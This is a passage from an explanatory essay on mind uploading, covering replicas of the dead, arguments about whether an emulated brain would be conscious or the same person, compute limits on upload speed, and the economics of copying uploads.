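There is a limit to this, which information theorists call the data processing inequality. If *g*(*T*) is anything that an AI works out from the traces, and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

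*I*(*B*; *g*(*T*)) ≤ *I*(*B*; *T*)

However clever the AI is, it can extract only information that is already in the traces. It could look for other evidence, such as a hotel register or a cousin's photographs, but if no trace of the holiday survives anywhere, it can only guess. Current models may still be far from this limit, so we can't infer from the inequality how much better a replica could get.

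Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of Park's replicas on the survey by about 4 percentage points. But accuracy rose by almost as much when the model was given only demographics, which suggests that the newer model didn't extract much more information from the interviews. GPT-4o also gave less consistent answers from one run to the next, and once the team corrected for this, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey. Peng and colleagues also tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1's best correlation of 0.23. None of these models is superhuman at understanding people, so these results are weak evidence about a model that was. They do count against expecting replicas to become faithful simply because language models keep improving.

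### Bots of the dead

Mourners began using replicas of the dead well before the technology was good. In 2016, the software entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda released a chatbot trained on the messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died the year before. Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to talk to a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death, which he created from only a short description and a sample of her messages. HereAfter AI took a more cautious approach, in which customers recorded stories about their lives and relatives could later ask questions and hear the answers in the person's own voice.

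There is little evidence on whether talking to a simulation of a dead person helps people grieve. For *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, some as a simulation of the person they had lost and others as a listener or friend. The mourners described several ways in which the bots had helped them cope. But they had all chosen to use chatbots, and people who found such bots upsetting may have quit early and never joined the study. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't know how the mourners would have done without the bots.

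Relatives can find a replica consoling even if it has almost none of the dead person's memories, because they remember the birthday presents and private jokes themselves and may fill in what the bot leaves out.

A replica also depends on whoever runs it. Nobody can restart the one that Wellyanto and colleagues built, because the team destroyed the processed messages when the study ended, as it had promised, and Google has retired the model. Commercial hosts can also fail. Character.AI, a companion service once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Most of its bots were fictional characters, but users could make one of anyone. In 2024, Drew Crecente found a bot of his daughter Jennifer, whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. The company removed it after the family complained.

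The assets Character.AI put up for sale included users' chats. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to selling them. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If someone's mindfile sat on such a service, the sale would give a stranger both the replica and the private material it was built from, including messages from friends who never agreed to this.

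## Would the upload be conscious, and would it be you?

Suppose an upload wakes, recalls things only the scanned person knew, and says it feels fine. Anyone considering uploading would still want to know whether it feels anything and, if so, whether it is the person who was scanned. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats these as separate questions, because your identical twin can be conscious without being you.

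A being is conscious, in this sense, if there is something it is like to be that being. No instrument measures this. An upload's claim to be conscious doesn't prove that it is, because a good copy of a brain will say what the original would say, whether or not the copy is conscious. Philosophers have therefore relied mostly on thought experiments.

### Swapping neurons for chips

The best-known argument that an upload would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers argues that they depend only on a system's functional organisation: which parts it has, which states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on the input. If two systems match at a level fine enough to fix everything they would do, they have the same experiences, whatever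 they consist of. He defends this by assuming the opposite and following it to a conclusion that is hard to believe:

1. Dave is watching a basketball game and having vivid experiences. Robot has exactly Dave's organisation, but in silicon, and experiences nothing.
2. Between Dave and Robot lies a series of systems, each with one more neuron swapped for a chip that does the same job. They all talk and behave like Dave.
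3. Somewhere along the series, experience disappears, either all at once or by fading.
4. It is unlikely to disappear all at once, because then a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, then someone in the middle, Joe, sees tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and feels a twinge where Dave has a throbbing headache. Yet Joe raves about the colours, complains about his head and believes what he says. A rational, attentive person is unlikely to be so wrong about his own experience.
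6. So the assumption is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

The philosopher John Searle imagined the middle of the series differently. As chips replace the patient's neurons, he feels himself going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could be having the horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle doesn't believe that the chips can think. This reply is convincing unless thoughts can change while everything in the head keeps working as before.

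Step 5 is more vulnerable. The blind stroke patients mentioned earlier, who insist that they can see, are badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as Dave's. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that this answer begs the question. If Joe's experience has faded, his ability to introspect has failed completely, and it looks healthy only to someone who already judges health by functional organisation. It is also unclear why a sceptic should trust Joe, since half of his brain is already chips, and the sceptic ignores Robot's claim to be conscious because its chips would produce that claim whether or not it was conscious.

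Step 4 has a weakness too. Mogensen notes that some researchers think ordinary experience comes in separate frames, with gaps we don't notice because we aren't conscious during them. If so, experience that blinks on and off is less bizarre than Chalmers suggests, though this doesn't explain why one particular neuron would make the difference.

Mogensen's own objection is that step 3 leaves out a possibility. Suppose a vivid experience is identical to a certain brain-wide pattern of activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as *brain* activity, just as it becomes less clear that a shrinking pile of sand is a heap. Halfway along, there is no fact about whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience. He definitely doesn't have a dim one, because that would be a different pattern. So the experience doesn't fade, no single replacement switches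 it off, and Joe doesn't see a tepid pink and mistake it for a vivid color.

This answer is consistent, but it works only for someone who already thinks that consciousness needs neurons and that experiences are brain-wide patterns, which neuroscientists dispute. It also implies that there may be no fact about whether Joe's headache hurts while he is complaining about it, which is not much easier to believe than the conclusion Chalmers wanted to avoid.

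Step 2 assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this, because some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste, and a perfect replacement might then need a metabolism of its own. Chalmers would answer that his principle covers only systems that share the brain's organisation, so it could be true even if no silicon system can share that organisation. That answer doesn't help someone who wants to be an upload. An emulation whose errors stayed below the brain's own noise would probably be close enough, since it would go on making the judgements that Dave might have made. A frozen emulation would not be close enough, because it couldn't learn.

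### Red, blue and a switch

Even if the argument works, the upload might see blue where Dave saw red. Chalmers has a further argument against this. He imagines replacing Dave's brain with silicon a tenth at a time, so that Dave's experience of an apple changes from red to blue over ten steps. At least one of those steps must make a noticeable difference. Chalmers then considers the person just before that step, with the next tenth installed in his head as a backup silicon circuit and a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.

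Flicking the switch back and forth would make the apple's colour "dance" before his eyes. But both circuits do the same job, so he would never remark on it, pause or even think that something odd had happened. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could stare at an apple while it turned from red to blue and not notice, so he concludes that the colour would not change.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance!* that this reasoning equivocates. One difficulty is that the man has to compare the blue apple with his memory of a red one to notice a change. If he recalls colours through the same circuit, the remembered apple would turn blue as well. Chalmers once considered this argument the stronger of his two, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers the one about fading.

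Both arguments also apply to some very strange systems. Chalmers accepts that a large population passing messages by radio, or a set of water pipes, would be conscious if it had a brain's organisation. Many people take this as a sign of a mistake in the arguments. Chalmers replies that 100 billion neurons do produce consciousness, which is just as surprising.

### Why the hardware might matter

Integrated information theory (IIT), devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies the opposite about ordinary computers. It holds that consciousness is integrated information, written Φ (phi). *The Problem with Phi* describes Φ as the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. The calculation has changed with each version of the theory, but two switches can illustrate the idea.

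Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Anyone who knows both current positions can work out both previous ones, which is 2 bits of information. A single switch's position gives no information about its own past, so the switches generate 0 bits separately and both bits are integrated. If each switch instead copies its own last position, the pair still generates 2 bits, but each switch generates one of them on its own, so the integrated information is zero.

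Φ, IIT's measure of consciousness, depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, not on what they compute. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that give the same outputs and pass through equivalent sequences of internal states, but differ in their connections and therefore in their consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition of emulation requires only the same rule for moving between states, so each network would emulate the others. Under IIT, an emulation that is perfect by that definition could still lack the original's experience.

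In an ordinary computer, a processor fetches a few numbers at a time, changes them and puts them back. Billions of simulated neurons may influence one another in the software, but the transistors don't have the corresponding connections. Tononi and Christof Koch therefore concluded in *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that under IIT this would be true whatever program such a computer ran. IIT researchers have checked the idea on a small scale by modelling a standard computer as it simulated a simple integrated system. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the computer's causal structure was fundamentally different from the simulated system's.

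IIT doesn't rule out uploading altogether. *The Problem with Phi* notes that Tononi and Koch would expect consciousness in neuromorphic hardware, meaning electronics physically connected like a brain. Someone who finds IIT convincing should therefore care about what kind of hardware runs their upload, and whether a host might move it to a different kind to save money.

IIT also conflicts with step 5 of Chalmers's argument. Suppose engineers replaced the neurons in Dave's head with chips wired the same way, then moved the chips' processing to a conventional server connected by radio. According to IIT, Dave would keep describing the basketball game, but his experience would disappear. Supporters of IIT accept this because they think systems that do the same things can differ in what they experience. Their evidence comes from human brains. For example, the cerebellum has most of the brain's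 neurons but seems to contribute little to consciousness. But every conscious human has both the right functions and the right physical wiring, so it is hard to see how such evidence could show which of the two is needed.

In the published version of *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. A simulation keeps the properties that depend only on organisation, and they disagree about whether consciousness is one of them. The star comparison illustrates IIT's answer but gives no independent reason to believe it.

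*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes up the same objection. It grants that a written description of a brain isn't conscious, and neither is a device that merely replays a recording of the brain's activity. A running machine may be conscious if its internal mechanism has the right causal organisation. The paper says this doesn't prove that consciousness depends on computation, or that today's digital computers have what human-like consciousness would need.

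### Whether consciousness needs life

Searle thought that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, so running the right program would never be enough to produce it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci takes a similar position in his reply to Chalmers, *Mind uploading* (2014). He compares consciousness with photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate step by step without producing any sugar.

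Seth has developed the biological view further than anyone else currently has. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, a newsletter, summarizes his prize-winning 2025 essay as arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems rather than to computation. Seth thinks the brain's basic job is to keep a body alive, and that feelings arise from that job. He also doubts that anyone can separate the brain's "software" from its cells. On his view, simulating a metabolism wouldn't make an upload conscious, because no simulated cell has to keep a real body alive.

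Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, builds on the related idea of mortal computation, which is computation tied so closely to one physical system that it ends when the system does. If Wang is right, an unconscious upload would be pointless, and a conscious upload's experiences would belong to it and not to the person who was uploaded.

The difficulty for all these views is naming the biological feature that matters. Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* notes that it isn't clear what a "close link" between consciousness and biology is supposed to be. If consciousness needed carbon chemistry, no electronic upload could have it. If it needed only a system that works to keep itself going, an upload in a robot that had to find its own power and repair itself might qualify. Readers have disagreed about how far Seth's longer academic paper meets this challenge.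 In *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a blogger who already doubted that computation was enough for consciousness reports being slightly less inclined towards the biological view after reading the paper.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then tuning the result until it thinks coherently. On current evidence, they consider it reasonable to give at least a 50 percent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that her interests matter about as much as an ordinary human's. They reason that Emma resembles humans, the one kind of thing everyone agrees is conscious, and so has many of the proposed markers of consciousness.

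Emma isn't an upload, since she is a blend of many people. An upload would copy one working brain, so it should be at least as good a candidate for consciousness as she is. The numbers are judgements, though, and someone committed to a biological theory of consciousness could reasonably choose one below 50 percent.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in February and March 2025, of 67 people who study digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible in principle. Of the types they considered, respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience.

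Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. They found participants partly through digital minds research groups and professional contacts. The sample included 18 people who research digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The 90 percent figure also covers every possible computer, including hardware unlike anything that exists now, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that an upload in an ordinary data centre would be conscious.

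### What makes someone the same person

Suppose the upload is conscious. Philosophers have three main accounts of what it takes for it to be you.

On the psychological view, you survive if someone in the future has the right continuity with your memories, intentions and character, as a conscious upload would. On the bodily view, you are a living organism or brain, and you end when it does. On the soul view, which philosophers now usually call the further-fact view, being you is a fact beyond those about bodies and memories. A soul might follow the information into the computer, but no test could detect whether it had.

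Chalmers finds the question of identity more puzzling than the question of consciousness, and gives an argument for each side. The pessimistic argument starts with a hypothetical case in which Dave's brain is scanned without being harmed. There are then two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in a computer.

1. DigiDave isn't Dave. BioDave still has Dave's body, and it seems natural that he should keep Dave's house and friends too.
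2. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the brain survives, he isn't Dave when the scan destroys it. Destroying BioDave does nothing to DigiDave.
3. So a destructive scan kills Dave and leaves a copy.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, offers a way to reject premise 2. Nozick held that a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. While BioDave is alive, he is the closer continuer of Dave. If the scan destroys him, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to someone else.

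Derek Parfit's answer is to care less about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies. If only one half survived the operation, we would probably say that the person had survived. It is hard to believe that saving the other half too would kill them. Yet the two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, because they would then be identical to each other, and they may be thinking different thoughts. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which you can have with two people at once. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply.

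The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo goes further in *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015), arguing that a person's consciousness continues in every branch, so Dave becomes both BioDave and DigiDave. Both would say they are Dave, which fits his account. But the view requires either giving up the basic rule that two things identical to a third are identical to each other, or using "identity" in a looser sense. His advice to someone facing a scan would be much the same as Parfit's.

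### An hour, a day or forty years

Suppose DigiDave starts running at noon, as soon as the scan ends, and BioDave dies an hour, a day or forty years later. The table shows whether Dave outlives BioDave according to each view, assuming DigiDave is conscious. It uses the usual form of the psychological view, which rules out survival as two people at once.

| View | One hour | One day | Forty years |
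|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | no: Dave ended at noon | same | same |
| Bodily | no: BioDave was Dave | same | same |
| Soul | nobody can tell | same | same |
| Closest continuer | perhaps: DigiDave is now the closest | perhaps | hardly |
| Parfit | nearly everything that matters does | all but a day of it does | much of it doesn't |
| Branching | yes, as DigiDave | yes | yes, but the other branch loses forty years |

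The psychological view gives the strangest result. It implies that Dave would have survived as DigiDave if the scanner had destroyed his brain at noon. Because the scanner left his brain intact for another hour, there were two equally good candidates for being Dave, so he ceased to exist, even though nobody died until one o'clock. This is a good reason to accept either Parfit's conclusion or a view that gives the living brain priority.

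The closest-continuer theory has trouble explaining the change at one o'clock. At half past twelve, DigiDave is a different person from Dave. Half an hour later he may become Dave, without anything changing in him and perhaps without his knowing. This is very difficult to accept after forty years, when DigiDave has had a long life of his own.

BioDave might not find this comforting. If he were dying an hour after the upload, Parfit would tell him that death is rather like losing his memory of that hour. Sedated patients often lose that much memory, but they expect to survive. If he were dying forty years after the upload, even Parfit couldn't offer much comfort, because BioDave might have grandchildren whom DigiDave has never met, and the two men would share only the first part of their lives.

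Keeping the scan switched off until BioDave dies would prevent the overlap, but the upload would still have no memory of the time since the scan. If that gap were an hour, it would wake up slightly confused, but if it were forty years, it would expect to see his wife as she was at the scan, when she had since grown old or died.

### Speeding up gradual replacement

Chalmers's optimistic argument uses the gradual replacement described earlier, with perfect parts. Surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. He is surely still Dave after the first month, and no later month seems more dangerous than the first. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, then the wholly artificial Dave at the end is the same person as the original.

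Ordinary brains also replace most of their matter over the years, and hardly anyone believes that this slowly kills us. That is a reason to doubt that Dave dies by 1 percent a month, as someone could argue if survival comes in degrees. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout. If his stream of consciousness never breaks, it is hard to say when he could have died.

Nothing in this argument seems to depend on the process taking 100 months, so Chalmers speeds it up to hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the whole brain goes at once, which is an instant destructive upload. With 86 billion neurons, the pace would be:

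| Time for the whole brain | Neurons replaced in a tenth of a second | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months | about 33 | 0.00000004% |
| 10 hours | about 240,000 | 0.0003% |
| 10 minutes | about 14 million | 0.02% |
| 10 seconds | 860 million | 1% |
| 1 second | 8.6 billion | 10% |
| 0.1 seconds | 86 billion | 100% |

Someone with a psychological view of identity would say the person survives in every case in this table, while someone who thinks we are living brains would say the person stops existing once too little living tissue is left. On the second view, replacing the tissue slowly only postpones that.

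Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that a person survives gradual uploading because of its half-artificial stages. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual uploading by appealing to "immanent causation", in which a thing's own earlier states produce its later ones. During gradual replacement, each partly artificial brain produces the next moment of its own activity, whereas scanning and copying puts a data file between the original brain's activity and the upload's.

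On this view, the person should stop surviving somewhere near the bottom of the table. If a typical neuron fires about once a second, most chips in the ten-second version would exchange a few spikes with living neurons before those neurons disappeared. In the one-second version, many chips would exchange none. If the whole replacement took less than a thousandth of a second, it would end before a single spike could finish, so the old and new parts would never work together.

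But speed may not be what matters. Surgeons could in principle take ten hours over the replacement while cold kept the brain silent, as in the heart operations described earlier, so no chip would ever exchange a spike with a living neuron. If Dave woke up afterwards, a defender of this view would have to say either that he had died during a slow operation or that shared activity wasn't needed. The defender would also find it hard to insist on an unbroken stream of consciousness, since the heart patients lose consciousness and still wake up as the same people.

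Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that the two methods are equivalent with respect to personal identity. Chalmers is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but he only leans towards thinking the same of destructive uploading and would hesitate to undergo it.

If the two methods are equivalent, both could be fatal. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider hold roughly this view. Schneider points out that ordinary objects move along continuous paths through space. A mind that moved from a skull in one city to a server in another would have to jump, which suggests that only information was transferred. The same information could also start ten uploads, and they can't all be you. Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading faces the same problems. The devices trained to imitate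 Dave's neurons could send a copy of their data to another machine, and there would again be two Daves.

The worry about jumping is stronger when the processing moves to a distant computer than when the chips stay inside the skull, because in the skull the brain changes its material without going anywhere. Parfit replies to the worry about duplicates by arguing that they rule out identity but not what matters in survival. Someone who can't accept that will probably find Schneider's conclusion convincing. Pigliucci does, and he regards destructive uploading as an elaborate way to die.

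### What philosophers think

In David Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and about 28 percent towards the view that it would be survival. Respondents weren't told whether the replacement was gradual or instant, so we can't tell how many would treat the two differently.

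The same survey asked about a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an exact copy from new matter. About 40 percent of respondents said the person would die, and 35 percent said the person would survive. The copy would still have a living brain, so the higher share who answered "death" for uploading probably comes partly from doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious.

Philosophers' answers depend heavily on their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67 percent of respondents with a psychological view said a person would survive the teletransporter and 22 percent said the person would die. Among those with a biological view, 12 percent chose survival and 70 percent chose death. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who preserve brains for a living are also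 divided over whether emulation would be genuine revival.

### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that you can decide whether to upload without settling any of this. His argument resembles Pascal's wager about God. If uploading works, you gain a longer and perhaps better life, but if it doesn't, you die and something else carries on under your name. Since nobody can rule out the second possibility, Agar thinks a healthy person would be irrational to take the risk.

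We can test this with invented numbers. Say Dave gives a 50 percent chance that his upload would be conscious and, if it is, a 40 percent chance that it would be him. His chance of surviving is 20 percent. If an upload lives for 1,000 years, a destructive scan today gives him 200 expected years. Dave is 45 and can expect another 40 years in his body, so by expected years alone he should upload, and Agar seems to be wrong.

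But Dave could also wait to upload until he is dying. If he has a 90 percent chance of still being able to upload then, he can expect 40 years plus 180, or 220 in total. Waiting is better as long as his chance of missing the opportunity, through a sudden accident for example, is below 20 percent. Agar also expects a society able to upload people to have very good medicine. If doctors could keep Dave's body going for 1,000 years, he would give up 800 expected years by uploading now.

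The result depends on how long uploads live. If they last 10,000 years, uploading now is worth 2,000 expected years and waiting is worth only 1,840. If uploads live long enough, almost any risk to Dave's present life looks worthwhile. This is a familiar problem with Pascal's wager too. Someone who cares more about the next 40 years than about the years after the first 9,000 can reasonably ignore this.

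For a dying person, the choice is much easier. Someone with three months left gives up only those months, so a 1,000-year upload is worth the gamble if the chance of survival is above 0.025 percent. If the scan happens only after legal death, the person gives up no time. IEET's *Can we upload our minds?*, a discussion of the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's doubts about uploading, reaches the same conclusion. Its writer wouldn't bet on surviving, but would have nothing to lose if death were coming anyway.

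A dying person has nothing to lose by uploading only if the worst outcome is death. The upload might be conscious, be that person, and be miserable. If a thousand miserable years would be as bad as a thousand good years would be good, the gamble stops being worthwhile once the bad outcome is as likely as the good one, even for someone with only a day to live.

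## Running faster and making copies

An upload's speedup factor is the subjective time it experiences divided by the calendar time that passes. At a factor of 1,000, it would live the thousand-year life in Agar's wager in one calendar year. Physics seems to allow this, since signals travel at about 100 metres a second along the fastest axons and about 200 million metres a second through optical fibre.

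### What limits the speed

The emulation described earlier needs 37,500 H100 chips to hold its 3 petabytes of synapse data in memory. With event-driven software, the arithmetic needs only about 4,700 of those chips to run at natural speed, so the processors could run the emulation about eight times that fast.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write their memory, runs out sooner. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, the software has to read and rewrite perhaps 64 bytes. If 170 trillion synapses each receive one spike a second, that comes to 11 petabytes a second. The chips can move about 112 petabytes a second when the data is ordered, but perhaps 10 to 30 percent of that when it is scattered, as synapse data is. So the emulation would run at one to three times natural speed.

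Signal delay limits how fast an emulation can run, and adding chips would not remove that limit. A spike takes roughly a millisecond to get from one neuron to the next, and the software has to deliver it within that simulated millisecond. At 1,000 times natural speed, the simulated millisecond lasts a millionth of a second. A message takes about that long to cross a data-centre network and come back, which leaves no time for calculation.

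Heat is the other problem. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips do, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. The emulation would therefore use about 50 megawatts, against 20 watts for a brain. Even if signals travelled instantly, reaching a speedup of 1,000 by adding chips would take at least 12 million of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at the equivalent of just over 15 million H100s in January 2026.

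Very fast uploads would need a different kind of computer, with memory and processing packed closely together. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined one made of tiny mechanical parts. He calculated that an upload could have a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall that moved 260 times as fast as ours, with a brain inside it that could keep up. It would use 16 watts and glow in air, so it might prefer to live underwater.

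Early emulations could easily run slower than a biological brain. The Fudan network ran at 1/120 of natural speed. Developers short of money could also keep most of the synapses in cheap, slow storage and fetch them as needed, which would slow the emulation. Such speeds might be good enough for research, but at the Fudan network's speed, an uploaded person would take 120 calendar years to experience one subjective year.

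### Living at different speeds

| Calendar time | At 1/120 | At 10 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network delay of 0.1 seconds | 0.8 milliseconds | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| A friend's 10-second reply | 0.08 seconds | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| An hour | 30 seconds | 10 hours | 42 days |
| A friend's night's sleep (8 hours) | 4 minutes | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| A day | 12 minutes | 10 days | 2.7 years |
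| A four-year term of office | 12 days | 40 years | 4,000 years |

At ten times natural speed, an upload would find talking to a biological friend tedious but possible. At 1,000 times, it would be more like exchanging letters. The upload could slow down for the conversation, or pause while the friend was speaking, so it wouldn't notice the wait. But its friends still running at 1,000 times speed would live through 42 days for every hour of conversation. If the upload stayed fast and phoned its biological sister once a week, it would experience 19 years between calls.

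Fast uploads would also have trouble talking to each other over long distances. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to get halfway round the world through fibre, which would feel like 100 seconds each way to uploads running a thousand times faster than humans. Within a single city, the delay would feel like half a second or less. Hanson expected the Earth to feel bigger to fast uploads, and presumably they would cluster in a few places.

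How much an upload gains at work from running faster depends on the job. At a thousand times human speed, a mathematician could do a career's worth of thinking in two weeks. A biologist waiting a month for cells to grow would experience 83 years of waiting, and would do better to pause until the cells were ready. Hanson thought early uploads would gain little from being much faster than their co-workers, because most of them would be biological and most physical processes would run at human speeds. Once enough uploads worked mainly with each other, whole communities could settle on a faster speed.

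Savings would also seem to grow very slowly to a fast upload. Money earning 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years, which an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as 14,000 years. Hanson expected interest rates to rise if fast uploads made the economy grow faster, which would greatly benefit people with savings who live at slower speeds.

Differences in speed might disrupt politics most. If a government allowed 30 days for comments on a new rule, uploads running a thousand times faster than biological people would live under the old rule for another 82 subjective years. Biological officials could not follow a dispute among uploads that began and ended overnight. Hanson argued that the best way to keep the peace was to let uploads live and work among everyone else, since separated groups tend to fight. But a large difference in speed would separate uploads from biological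 people even if the law allowed them to mix.

In one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed, a community of uploads would live through 1,000 subjective years. About that much time separates us from the only manuscript of *Beowulf*, whose English almost nobody can now read without training. The uploads' language might drift less, because languages change partly as each generation of children learns them afresh, and these would be the same adults throughout. Hanson also suspected that a mind might stop learning, or break down, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, which an upload at this speed would reach within months or a few years.

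### Backups and copies

An emulation's state is data, so a host can save it. If the running upload is destroyed, the host can restart it from its latest backup, losing only the memories formed since that backup. Saving the state to nearby storage could take less than a minute, because thousands of chips can each write their share at the same time. Sending a 3-petabyte state to another city over a single 400-gigabit link would take about 17 hours.

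The host could also start the saved state while the original was still running, which would create two workers with the same skills, memories and passwords. If the software were deterministic and both received the same input, they would stay identical. In practice, someone would speak to one first, or they would be in different virtual rooms, and they would begin to diverge. At 1,000 times natural speed, each would have about six weeks of separate memories after an hour.

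A copy could also exist for just one task. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer might do this:

1. Save a worker's state regularly and find the moment of peak performance, when the worker is rested, interested and undistracted.
2. When a short task comes in, start a copy from that moment.
3. Delete the copy when it finishes, and give its hardware to a fresh copy for the next task.

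Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour, because every task would begin with a worker at their best and the employer wouldn't pay for time spent asleep. For longer tasks, the employer could let one copy study the problem, save it again, and start the short-lived copies from there.

Deleting the copy throws away everything it learned, apart from what it wrote down. Merging it back into the original would be far better, but this is much harder than splitting, because somebody has to work out which changes in each brain matter and how to combine them. The host can split an upload just by copying a file, without understanding what is in it.

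Merging two copies by averaging their synapse strengths could damage what each had learned. Suppose a synapse had a strength of 1.0 when the copies separated, then rose to 1.4 in one copy as she learned French and fell to 0.6 in the other as part of a memory of a friend's funeral. The average is 1.0, the original strength, so both the French and the memory of the funeral could be damaged. Programmers can routinely merge two edited versions of a document because most edits are to different lines, but memories seem to share synapses. Each copy would also have grown new synapses and lost old ones.

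Merging copies might work if they had been apart for only a few minutes and had changed few of the same synapses. Engineers sometimes average artificial neural networks trained separately from the same starting point, with surprisingly good results. But no one has tried anything like this on a model of a brain. Hanson thought merging minds would require so much understanding of how the brain is organised that it would mark the end of the upload era.

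### How many emulations today's chips could run

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If each human emulation needed 20,000 H100s, that would be enough to run 2,000 emulations, with nothing left for any other use of AI.

The forecast of 40 million looks about right, or a little low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would raise Epoch's earlier total of 15 million to 39 million. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a higher starting figure of 21.3 million for the end of 2025. The same growth would raise that to about 55 million, enough for nearly 2,800 emulations. Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips are typically uncertain by a factor of two, and they include chips not yet in operation.

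The figure of 20,000 chips per emulation is more doubtful. That many H100s have 1.6 petabytes of memory between them, about half of the 3 petabytes at the low end of the earlier estimate. The emulation would fit only if its builders could discard a large share of the weakest synapses without harming the person, and nobody has shown that they could. If each emulation needs the full 3 to 5 petabytes and each H100-equivalent has 80 gigabytes, 40 million H100-equivalents could hold roughly 640 to 1,070 emulations. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, enough for between 27 and 45. The true numbers depend on the mix of chips, because analysts count H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed and not by memory.

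All of this assumes event-driven software. Without such software, one emulation would need about 27 million terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI has estimated that the AI chips shipped over several years have a combined bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, which is enough for two emulations.

### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson's 1994 essay asks what happens to an economy once uploads are cheap to copy and still do work that no machine can. He imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist:

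1. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her spouse, her job and her possessions, and the copy would start from nothing.
2. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages cover some minimum standard of living.
3. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt, with a loan to buy her own hardware.
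4. So she keeps agreeing until the extra lawyers have pushed wages down to her minimum.
5. A few such people in the profession are enough. Wages fall to roughly the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are now copies of her.

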